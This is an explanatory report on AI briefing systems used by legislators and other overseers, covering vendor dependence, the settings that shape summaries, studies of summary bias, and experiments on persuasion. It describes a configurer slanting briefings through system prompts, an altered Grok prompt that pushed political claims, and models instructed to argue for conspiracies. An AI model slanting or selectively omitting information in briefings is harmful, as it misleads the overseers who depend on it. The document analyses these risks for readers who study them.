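AI can make a legislator less dependent on lobbyists and party leaders but more dependent on the companies that supply the AI. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to halt advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. A legislator who asks ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Claude to summarise the arguments about that bill is relying on a company with a large financial interest in the answer. None of the reports on Congress describes a vendor slanting answers about its own regulation. But a legislator cannot easily check for this, and even an unintended bias could affect many offices at once.

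Congress has also made itself dependent on AI companies in more ordinary ways, through pricing and training. When the House adopted Copilot, many AI companies were offering their services to the federal government for $1, and Axios reported that the Speaker's office was discussing this price. Microsoft delivers the official Copilot training, which began in February 2026. Cheap software and free training help offices with small budgets, but they also make it harder to switch products once staff have built their routines around one.

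Some information companies serve both an overseer and the agency it oversees. FiscalNote sells an AI product that tracks and forecasts legislation and helps write policy reports. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that the company claims to have clients in all three branches of the federal government, though it hasn't disclosed which bodies use this product. If a committee and an agency both got their information from it, the committee could mistake the agency's agreement for independent confirmation.

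The CIA has a different worry about vendors. Ellis said that it "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, and that it wants several suppliers. He didn't name a company, but a few weeks earlier Anthropic had refused to loosen restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by ordering its agencies to phase the models out. An overseer who relied on one product for briefings could therefore lose it over a dispute unrelated to briefings.

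Several institutions are trying to gain more control. Hemingway plans to evaluate models that run on the Senate's own computers. The Library of Congress wants $5.4 million for a central AI platform that would help the research service prepare briefings, among other uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). Wilson opposes multiyear contracts for custom models because she expects commercial products to overtake them before delivery. She would give support agencies small budgets to compare at least two products before committing to one.

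A model that runs in the Senate's own data centre can't disappear when its developer changes its terms, and nobody outside can quietly update it. But it would have tendencies from its training that the Senate didn't choose. The Sergeant at Arms, whom the Senate elects, would also configure it for every office that used it, so a senator in the minority might trust a commercial company more.

### Human and AI briefers compared

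An overseer with an AI briefing still depends on someone else's selection of facts, but the dependence has different strengths and weaknesses.

| | Human briefer | AI briefing system |
|---|---|---|
| Visible interests | Readers often know the briefer's employer or party | Readers may know the vendor but rarely see the instructions |
| Answerability | The overseer can question the briefer, and sometimes dismiss them | Only the people who configure or use the system can answer for it |
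| Shared errors | Common among staff with similar beliefs and contacts | Common among offices that use the same model |
| Cost of a second opinion | Hours or days of an expert's time | Minutes, sometimes for less than a dollar |
| Repeating the task under other instructions | The briefer remembers the first attempt | Possible in a new session, with access to the record and settings |

Legislators in Zelizer's experiments knew that the citizen advocate wanted something from them. They learn about an AI's settings mainly when one blocks a request, as when Copilot declines to criticise a political party. The person using the AI has interests too. An aide may have asked a chatbot for the best arguments in favour, and the legislator who reads the briefing sees neither that request nor the answer the aide rejected.

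A senator can ask an aide what they left out and judge from experience whether to believe the reply. A chatbot will answer the same question, but models' stated priorities have proved a poor guide to what they include in a summary. A senator can hold the aide responsible for checking the chatbot's work, but few offices seem to do this systematically. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, which carries out unannounced spot checks, is an exception.

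A language model has no career to lose, so nobody can frighten it into avoiding a subject. But an official who controls the AI system can still keep a subject out of an overseer's briefings by deleting a line from the system's instructions, and perhaps nobody else will ever find out. To get human analysts to drop a subject, the official would have to let them know somehow, and one of them might tell a senator or a journalist.

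The argument about shared errors also supports both sides. Suppose aides in five offices read the same bill, and each has a one in ten chance of missing its main flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 bills. If the offices instead use one chatbot with the same failure rate, and each failure affects all of them, they will all miss the flaw once in ten bills, and no office will be able to warn the others. The real rate of shared misses would be lower, since the chatbot's summaries vary with the request and by chance.

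But human aides can make the same mistakes too, as their shared misjudgments of local opinion showed. Having hundreds of separate offices doesn't protect Congress from an error that nearly all of them make. With a shared AI system, someone can at least correct the error once for everyone. Caputo argues that in benefits decisions, overturning one official's decision does little to change what thousands of others do, whereas a correction to a shared system applies to every later case. But whoever configures the system could spread a slant just as efficiently.

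AI's clearest advantage is probably that it makes second opinions easy to get. AEI's *Can Congress Use AI* quotes a trainer who shows congressional staff the approved models side by side so they can see how the answers differ. If one model calls a provision a tax credit and another calls it a deduction, the aide knows to ask a lawyer. Agreement is less informative, because the models may miss the same things. If each of two models misses an important provision 20 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both miss it 4 per cent of the time. But if the second model misses 60 per cent of what the first one misses, both miss it 12 per cent of the time. An aide who sees two matching summaries can't tell whether the models' errors are related.

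An AI can write a briefing again under different instructions without remembering the first one, which a human aide can't do. The company with the hospital ordering agent could generate 20 briefings from the full record with the instruction to be "constructive" and 20 without it, then count how many in each group mention the ignored cancellations. This would show how the instruction changes the briefing, but not how it changes the board's vote. All 40 briefings would have to come from the same version of the model, and the board member would need access to the record and the system prompt to run the comparison.

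### Which findings about human staff still apply?

The results about selective but truthful briefings apply to AI with little change, because they don't depend on who makes the selection. The results about motives apply to the people who configured or prompted the model.

Zelizer's estimate of how much a briefing raised cosponsorship is not a reliable forecast for AI, because legislators heard most of his briefings in person. An AI-written page that a trusted aide explains is similar, but one that arrives unrequested by email is more like the lobbyists' research, which had no detectable effect. Hulse's use of AI differs from both because she asks the questions. She may take the answers more seriously for that reason, but none of the legislative experiments tested briefings that legislators had requested.

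AI tools might make it easier to avoid out-of-date briefings, which were apparently a problem in Zelizer's first experiment. An office could update its briefing whenever the text changed, as long as someone remembered to run the tool again and the legislator read the new version.

Research has found that aides misjudge their voters' opinions, but that could change too if AI made figures on local opinion easier to find. Senator Elizabeth Warren already uses ChatGPT to look up demographic information, and an aide could ask for estimates of local opinion just as quickly. This would help only if reliable estimates existed, the chatbot found them and aides thought to ask.

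In Curry's account, party leaders gain power over members by leaving them too little time to read bills and by restricting access to the text. AI weakens the first tactic, since an office can quickly summarise a long bill or compare the committee's version with a late rewrite. It doesn't help when leaders won't release a text, or let aides read it only on paper in a committee's office. Leaders who find that short deadlines no longer keep members uninformed might rely more on this kind of secrecy.

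The effect on cue-taking is harder to predict. Members with their own AI briefings might have less need to follow a colleague, and Fong's estimate of how many votes depend on such cues would then be too high for the future. But a colleague can also tell them how a vote will look to their party or their voters, which they might not trust a chatbot to judge. If a member and a colleague used the same chatbot, the colleague's advice would still feel like a second opinion even when it rested on the same summary.

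AI tools don't automatically come with the protections that official research agencies offer. The Congressional Research Service keeps members' questions confidential, but a member who asks a chatbot an awkward question on a House account has to trust the House's administrators and the vendor to keep it private.

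## Which settings of an AI briefing system change what the reader learns?

When a legislative aide asks a chatbot to summarise a bill, that request is only the last of many instructions the chatbot receives. The table lists seven settings for the board member's briefing on the hospital ordering agent and, for each, one way it could have kept out the engineer's finding on page 1,912.

| Setting | Who usually controls it | How it could keep the finding out |
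|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's developer | Raters preferred summaries that gave results and skipped details of testing |
| Choice of model | The vendor or the company's IT department | A different model would have included it |
| System prompt | The developer, the vendor and the company, who can each add instructions | "Be constructive" favours good news |
| Documents the system can open | IT staff, and the makers of the search software | The engineer's notes are in a folder that the system can't open |
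| Template and length | Whoever prepares the board's papers | The headings are "Benefits", "Costs" and "Timetable" |
| Refusal rules | The developer and the company | A ban on medical advice makes the model avoid passages about wrong orders |
| User's request | The staff member | "Summarise the case for release" doesn't ask for it |

Some of these settings limit what the others can do. If the search software passes only 40 pages to the model, the other 2,960 can't affect the briefing, even if the system prompt requires a full list of risks. Such software often ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the request, so for "Is the agent ready for release?" it might rank the launch plan above a note about an order that went ahead after a pharmacist cancelled it.

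The staff member controls the request and perhaps the template, and may never have seen the system prompt. The developer controls the training but doesn't know this board exists. Quite possibly, nobody involved knows all seven settings.

### Three accurate briefings from one page

Suppose the whole record were a single page with six findings:

- The agent chose the right medicine and quantity in 396 of 400 test runs.
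- It cut the time needed to place an order from 11 minutes to two.
- Pharmacists cancelled an order in 56 of the runs, and the agent carried on with it in 14 of them.
- Engineers traced nine of those 14 failures to a delay in the messaging software, which they expect to fix within a month.
- They can't explain the other five.
- An outside tester advises the company to delay the release until it has repeated the test.

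Here are three invented briefings that an AI system might write from this page under different settings. A real system's wording would vary from one run to the next.

| Settings | Briefing |
|---|---|
| The system can read the whole page. The prompt reads "Be concise and constructive." | The agent chose the right medicine and quantity in 99 per cent of test runs and cut ordering time from 11 minutes to two. Engineers have traced most cancellation failures to a messaging delay and expect to fix it within a month. |
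| The system can read the whole page. The prompt reads "Put unresolved risks first." | When pharmacists cancelled an order, the agent carried on in a quarter of cases. Engineers cannot explain five of the 14 failures. An outside tester advises delaying the release until the company has repeated the test. |
| The system can read the first three findings only. The prompt reads "Be neutral." | The agent chose the right medicine and quantity in 396 of 400 test runs. It carried on with a cancelled order in 14 runs (3.5 per cent). Ordering time fell from 11 minutes to two. |

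A fact-checker would pass all three briefings. The 14 failures are both a quarter of the cancelled orders and 3.5 per cent of the test runs. The first briefing gives no failure rate, and "most" is accurate for nine out of 14.

The system never received the tester's advice, so the neutral prompt did not produce the fullest briefing. An auditor who read only the prompt would find nothing wrong with it.

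### How often does a summary change the tone?

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how far AI summaries depart from their sources when nobody is trying to slant them. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, four models summarised 1,000 news interviews from CNN and NPR and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86 per cent of cases, and the researchers counted each difference as a change of framing.

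That figure is the average of eight rates, which ranged from 14.5 to 34.5 per cent. The highest came from Phi-3-mini, a small model, on the product reviews. Most changes were to or from "neutral". In the news interviews, fewer than 1 per cent of summaries turned a positive source negative or a negative one positive.

Some of the changes are probably labelling errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini. In a check on 500 reviews, its labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92 per cent of the time. If it mislabelled 8 per cent of all texts, and its errors on a review and on the summary were unrelated, about 15 per cent of faithful summaries would count as changed. Three of the four models had change rates between 14.5 and 16 per cent on reviews. The real error is probably smaller, because a review and its summary tend to be ambiguous in the same way, but the study doesn't show how much smaller.

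One of the paper's examples shows the difficulty. A buyer likes a Samsung tablet's apps and wallpaper but complains about its storage, speakers and battery, and decides to return it. The judge labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary gives less space to the praise, but it mentions both the apps and the return, and many people would consider it fair.

Alessa and colleagues also found that 5.94 per cent of summaries gave too much weight to the opening of the source. They used software to score how similar each summary was to each third of its source, and counted the summary as biased if its score for the first third exceeded its score for the middle third by more than a fixed margin. They had no human summaries for comparison. News interviews and reviews often begin with their main point, so a good human summary might also be counted as biased.

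The most useful result for configurers is that asking a model to be unbiased was unreliable. One of the study's 18 remedies was a prompt telling the model to be an unbiased summariser, cover every part of the text and preserve its tone. On the product reviews, this prompt reduced Phi-3-mini's rate of changed labels from 34.5 to 25.5 per cent but raised one Llama model's rate from 14.9 to 24 per cent. Another Llama model's rate barely changed, but the share of its summaries that favoured the opening of the text rose from 7 to 22.9 per cent. All four models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models may follow such an instruction better, but a configurer would have to test that.

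### Loaded wording in one-sentence summaries

A summary can frame a story without changing its tone from positive to negative. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) looked for loaded wording, blame, selective emphasis and other signs of a particular interpretation in 15,499 summaries of BBC news stories by 27 AI systems. The human summaries in their dataset are one sentence long, so a writer has to leave out nearly everything. In one example, the human summary said a study had found that South African shops sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. An AI system wrote that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals".

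Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert in linguistics then labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert when unsure. The expert labelled as framed 77.8 per cent of the summaries that the models had voted "framed" and 16.3 per cent of those they had voted "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi used these two percentages to correct the framing rate for every system.

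Many of the larger models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama, framed stories more often than the BBC's human writers. The human writers framed about 53 per cent of political stories and 31 per cent of health and science stories, so a briefing that matched them wouldn't be neutral. Smaller models often framed stories less, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any clear interpretation.

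Systems given extra training on these human-written BBC summaries framed less often than the versions without it, by 8 to 19 percentage points. A developer can therefore change how much a system interprets the news by choosing different training examples, and a customer who writes the prompt may not know which examples the developer used.

The corrected rates are approximate. Scores could range only from 16.3 per cent, for a system that never framed its summaries, to 77.8 per cent, for one that always did. The correction assumes that the voting models made the same mistakes with every system. Because the labels describe the summary alone, some "framed" summaries may faithfully reflect a slant in the original article. The systems are from 2024 or earlier, and a two-page board briefing has room for context that a single-sentence summary lacks.

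### Who gets left out of a debate?

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) test this more directly for legislators in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*. They had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches in all. To measure how well a summary represented each speaker, they asked a sixth model to reconstruct from it what that person had said, then scored the reconstruction by its similarity to the original speech. Speakers whom the summary left out scored close to zero.

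This method catches errors that ordinary scores miss. If John supports spending more on doughnuts and Paul opposes it, a summary that swaps their positions still uses nearly the same words as a correct one. Three people checked the sixth model's reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96 per cent of them accurate.

When a model summarised a debate in one go, it tended to represent speakers in the middle poorly. The two Claude models favoured people who spoke early, while two smaller models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured those at the end and ignored many in the middle. GPT-5 had the smallest bias, though the paper is inconsistent about whether it had any. Instructing the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not significantly change this bias in any of them.

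Changing the workflow changed what the reader learned. In the version that worked best, the model first summarised each speech separately, noting the speaker's issues, positions, arguments and proposals. It then summarised each of these categories across all the speeches and combined the results into one text. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's scores as estimated from the paper's statistical model, where 1 would be a perfect match.

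| Speaker's place in the debate | Summarised in one go | Summarised in stages |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Middle | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Last | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The first speakers lost some of their advantage and everyone else gained. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study because only the workflow differed, while the model and the speeches stayed the same. The bias in the one-step summaries is harder to interpret because the analysis didn't adjust for speakers' roles. In the European Parliament, the member responsible for a report usually speaks near the beginning and the European Commission often replies at the end, and a good summary might give both more space.

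In the one-step summaries of debates, Claude Sonnet 4 did worst on material about two-thirds of the way through, which is roughly where page 1,912 falls in a 3,000-page record. Technical records differ from debates, but whoever decides the order of the documents may be influencing the briefing without realising it.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that summaries by the Claude models included more of what left-of-centre parties had said. Phi-4 had a similar bias, which became measurable only after the staged workflow stopped it from leaving out so many speakers. The difference came mainly from omission, with little sign that the models misrepresented the other parties. However, the study compared real speeches, which differed in more than their politics. Attaching different party names to the same speech would be a cleaner test.

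Speakers of languages with less text online also fared worse, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Some of this gap may come from meaning lost in translation or from flaws in the software that compared the texts.

Newer models still have habits of this kind. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Readers who didn't know who wrote each summary ranked the human one above the model's in 66 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model. They rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful, by up to half a point on a five-point scale, but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude as more coherent.

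All five models also followed the order of the source more closely than the human writers did. If a company's engineers put the benefits first and the failures in an appendix, an AI briefing is likely to keep them in that order unless someone asks for a different one.

### Six models with the same checklist

An institution that changes its AI vendor may also change what its briefings emphasise. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models the same prompt and the same five policy documents. Each model scored every document from 0 to 100 on 31 items, such as export controls or whistleblower protection, which the researchers combined into five areas. The table shows the models' scores in four of those areas for the AI provisions of the 2026 defence bill, rounded to whole numbers.

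| Model | National security | Safety and security | Industrial policy | Civil and human rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 46 | 28 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 44 | 38 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 55 | 48 | 19 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 59 | 19 | 24 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 39 | 34 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64 | 44 | 34 | 19 |

All six models identified the same main area for each of the five documents, including national security for the defence bill, but their scores for other areas differed. Gemini's safety score for the defence bill was almost three times Grok's, and Grok's civil and human rights score for the European Union's Digital Markets Act was twice GPT-5.2's.

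Carvão and colleagues go further and argue that commercial models flatten policies by concentrating on the most obvious theme. They base this on a comparison with their own system, which measures how similar in meaning each passage is to each checklist item and gave much more even scores. That system is a doubtful standard. It gave the Sherman Act, an 1890 American law against monopolies, 41.2 for antitrust and 40.7 for national security. It also gave Colorado's AI law 54 for antitrust, while all six commercial models gave it zero. Zero seems closer to the truth. The researchers themselves say that more even scores don't make their system superior.

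The comparison was also uneven. The researchers' system covered whole documents in short passages, but the commercial models received at most 35,000 characters, which is only part of a long law. A provision near the end could have scored zero because the model never received it.

The same team reported the results in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026). When they asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok what the Biden administration's rule on exporting AI technology was about, all three described it as a national security measure. When given the detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards and audits, but Grok still treated it mainly as an export control. In nearly two-thirds of cases, Grok put more than 70 per cent of its total score on a single area.

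Carvão and colleagues argue that this pattern is systematic because it also appeared in a larger set of 883 documents. The larger set makes chance a less likely explanation, but the prompt could still have affected the results, because the models received the same prompt structure both times. The researchers also acknowledge that the study can't separate the effects of training from those of system prompts and product design. In addition, the models gave scores instead of writing summaries. It is reasonable to expect that a model which gives safety 19 out of 100 would also give it little space in a briefing, but the study didn't test this.

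### Settings that somebody chose

These studies mostly concern unintended bias. They provide fairly good evidence that it exists, though its size depends heavily on the model and on how researchers measure it. None of them found a developer or customer slanting summaries on purpose. Individual cases show that people do deliberately change what a chatbot will say about politics, but nobody has measured how those changes affected a legislator's briefing.

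The House of Representatives, for example, uses a version of Copilot that is designed to refuse requests to criticise a party, politician or political group, including requests for hostile tweets, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer. It is unclear whether Microsoft or the House chose this rule, and whether it applies when an aide wants a summary of somebody else's criticism. If it does, a briefing on a committee report that blames an administration for a failure could leave out the blame. The aide would at least see a refusal and could try another chatbot.

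The people affected by a change to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, got no such notice. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of the version that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok then repeatedly brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to a company statement quoted by IT-Online, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke xAI's internal policies.

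xAI called the change unauthorised and said that whoever made it had got round the company's review process, but Neowin (2025) reported that it didn't reveal who was responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff watch for problems around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and that xAI hadn't clarified whether the May change was the cause.

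If xAI's account of the May incident is accurate, one person with access to the prompt could change what a widely used chatbot told people about a political subject. Users noticed because the change was clumsy. They would have been much less likely to notice a prompt that made Grok leave out one side's best argument when summarising a dispute. Publishing the prompts makes such an instruction harder to hide, provided the published prompt is the one in use.

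Other configurers announce their rules in advance. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* explains that an earlier version put OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of developers who build products on its models, then the user's. OpenAI intended that version to cover every reason its models should refuse a request.

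OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Five values should now guide its models, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. A vendor can therefore tell an OpenAI model to write two pages, and a staff member can ask for the risks first, but neither can remove those boundaries.

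Boundaries like these could protect the board member, for example by stopping a vendor from ordering the model to lie to her. They would probably not prevent the first of the three invented briefings, which contains no false statement and follows an ordinary instruction about tone. The October revision also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, because OpenAI wants its models to use judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. That may well produce better briefings, but a reader can now learn less from the document about how a model writes by default.

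### Is a developer's influence a security risk?

The developer's power over its model has also become a legal question in the United States. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government had refused to accept any restrictions on how it used Claude.

On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for its speech. The two designations rest on different laws, so the rulings don't directly contradict each other.

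The government's concern about dependence is reasonable. A buyer who can't inspect a model's training has to trust the people who did it, and a developer that disagrees with a customer about how to use the model has a motive to influence the model. But every AI developer is able to do this, and being able to doesn't mean a developer has done it. A government that replaced Claude with another company's model would still depend on a developer's choices. The California ruling points to a different danger, that officials may use their power as customers to punish a developer for its views. If that worked, other developers might adjust their models to please the government, and legislators who used the same models to check on the government would be reading output affected by those adjustments.

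The dispute continues. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reported that the company requested the rehearing on 13 October. The September ruling still stood as of mid-November.

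## Do AI summaries change what readers think and decide?

A slanted briefing gives whoever configured it power over an overseer only if it changes what she thinks or does. Zelizer's experiments on legislators couldn't measure the effect of slant, but several researchers have since tested slanted AI summaries on members of the public.

### Twelve search results, two opposite summaries

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. The researchers had registered their main hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

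About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word summary of the results by GPT-4o, which had been instructed to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary contained only information already on the page, so it could change people's minds only through selection and emphasis.

The table shows how far each summary moved people towards its own stance on a six-point scale, compared with people who saw no summary.

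| What people reported | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
| Position on regulating it | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

The effects on attitudes are each about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Two groups had the same twelve results but ended up 0.77 points apart because the person who configured the model gave it opposite instructions for each group.

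The question about regulation is the closest to an overseer's decision, and the favourable summary had almost no effect on readers' answers to it. This offers only limited reassurance, because those readers could also see four results about harms on the same page, while the board member deciding on the hospital ordering agent has only her two-page briefing. The summaries of harms appear to have affected answers about intentions and regulation more than the summaries of benefits did, but the difference was not statistically clear.

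Readers who knew little about a topic were easier to persuade of its benefits. A favourable summary changed attitudes by about 0.19 points more for each step down a six-point scale of familiarity. An overseer reading outside their field, such as a retired finance director reading about software, may therefore be more easily swayed by a favourable summary. Familiarity made little difference to the effect of summaries about harms. However, participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so the summary may have influenced the rating.

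The summary affected attitudes more when it was at the top of the page than in the middle, but its position made no clear difference to intentions or views on regulation. Most people finished the study in less than five minutes, and nobody could click on the results to read further. Some pages contained false health claims, which the researchers corrected afterwards, so the study didn't test only accurate summaries.

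### Would you buy this headlamp?

Alessa and colleagues measured how often AI summaries change a text's tone. The published version of their study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), adds an experiment on readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Readers of the summaries chose to buy in 84 per cent of cases, and readers of the original reviews in 52 per cent.

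The researchers describe this as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, so the summaries increased purchases by about 62 per cent in relative terms. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* instead describes the task as a choice between two manufacturers, and adds that people would pay 4.5 per cent more for the favourably summarised product.

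This is a large effect, but the researchers chose summaries with extreme changes of framing, such as from negative to positive. Across all the models they tested, 26 per cent of summaries changed the source's tone to any degree. If all of those raised purchases by 32 points and the rest had no effect, the average increase would be about eight points. The real average is probably much lower, because many changes are milder and some make a product sound worse.

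The experiment was also added late. The paper's peer reviews show that the version submitted in July 2025 had no human participants. The researchers mentioned a "pilot study" on decisions in their reply, and the academic in charge of the reviews encouraged them to include it. The experiment is good evidence that a badly distorted summary can change a choice, but weak evidence about ordinary summaries.

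### The source that comes first

If an overseer reads both the briefing and the record, does the record correct any slant in the briefing? *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar question with 278 American adults and four products sold on Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags.

Each participant imagined buying the product for a friend. They read the seller's description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and finally the other. After each stage they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The summaries came from Amazon, but the researchers reversed the judgments in them to make matching positive and negative versions. A camera that was "easy to use" in one version was difficult to use in the other.

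The table shows how far the summaries moved people's attitudes in the expected direction. The figures are calculated from the study's statistical model for someone with an average earlier rating.

| When people read the AI summary | Negative summary | Positive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |
| After the reviews | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |

Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones, though sellers' descriptions may have left many ratings too high for a positive summary to raise them much. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the reviews and the sellers' descriptions disagreed, people moved more towards the reviews.

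So readers can recover from a misleading summary if they go on to read the source. In this experiment, the researchers showed everyone the source, which was only four short reviews. Reading the engineer's note on page 1,912 could correct the board member's first impression in the same way, but she would have to find it.

### What people say they relied on

After each product, participants ranked the three sources by how helpful they had been. On average, they ranked the reviews well above the seller's description, and the AI summary slightly below the description. They ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6 per cent of cases, but according to Wang and colleagues, it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in 27 to 28 per cent.

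The exact ratio is doubtful. In another comparison in the same paper, participants ranked the reviews higher in about 28 per cent of cases even though the summary had influenced them more. Both figures can be right only if participants almost never recognised the summary's greater influence, which doesn't fit with how often they ranked it first. The researchers may have treated ties differently in the two calculations.

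The way the study measured influence is also a problem. A reader might see a negative summary, lower their rating by two points, and then read negative reviews that confirm it. The study would attribute the whole change to the summary and none to the reviews, because the rating doesn't change again. But the reader could reasonably say the reviews were more helpful, since they provided the evidence. This may explain some of what Wang and colleagues call unrecognised reliance. They hadn't planned the analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

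Participants had some sense of what had influenced them, since those who ranked a source higher tended to have moved more in response to it, but the relationship was modest. An overseer who says she "only glanced at" the AI summary and formed her own view may therefore be wrong. If an institution asked its board members how much they relied on AI briefings, they would probably underestimate it.

### Why scepticism didn't protect readers

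Many of the people in Wang and colleagues' experiment distrusted AI. One wrote, "I listen to people over AI." The summaries still influenced them, particularly when the summaries came first. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people with less trust in AI were less affected by favourable summaries, but trust made no clear difference to how much unfavourable summaries changed attitudes.

A sceptical reader knows she should discount a summary, but she doesn't know by how much or what it left out. Suppose the briefing raises the board member's confidence in the ordering agent from 50 to 80 per cent. She reminds herself that an AI wrote it and lowers her confidence to 70. If the full record would have justified only 30, she is still further from that figure than before she read the briefing, and she may feel safer because she has allowed for bias.

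Knowing that an AI wrote a text doesn't seem to make readers much less likely to be persuaded by it. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. The messages changed their views on public policies by almost ten points, whether the label said that an AI or a human expert had written them. Most participants believed the labels.

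People may even be easier to persuade when they think an AI is making the argument. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's opinion. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people regard an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were also more receptive to opposing arguments when they thought an AI had written them.

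Tomaino's result may not apply directly to printed briefings, because a reader can't have a back-and-forth argument with one. But a board member who thinks of an objection to a colleague's memo might raise it with the colleague, while she may not pursue the same objection to an AI summary.

Knowing a writer's aim seems to help readers more than knowing who or what the writer is. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a test on 60 British policy issues, which the researchers chose because AI had been persuasive on them before. Disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade reduced its effect on every issue, by at least an estimated two percentage points, whereas an AI label had little effect. This fits the economic models of disclosure, in which the reader has to know which side the sender is on. It also suggests that labelling the board member's briefing "AI-generated"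 would help her less than telling her "a product manager asked for the case for release".

General knowledge of AI may help a little. In the experiments in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), people who already knew more about AI were only slightly less affected by a biased model. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about teaching people, as its title indicates.

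Trust in an AI is also a poor guide to whether it is misleading people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI system about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the AI to argue for or against the theory, and it changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions. Participants it argued into believing a conspiracy found it more informative and collaborative than the others did, and reported more trust in AI afterwards.

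Telling the model to provide only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies. That is encouraging, but the same instruction would do less against a selective briefing, because a product manager with a fairly good system has many more true statements to choose from than a conspiracy theorist does.

### Can experts tell who wrote a summary?

Readers can't necessarily tell from the prose when to be sceptical. For *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 readers with expertise in machine learning, most of whom had or were studying for a doctorate. The researchers gave them abstracts, the short summaries that open research papers. Some were the authors' originals, some were originals edited by a language model, and some were written entirely by the model from the rest of the paper.

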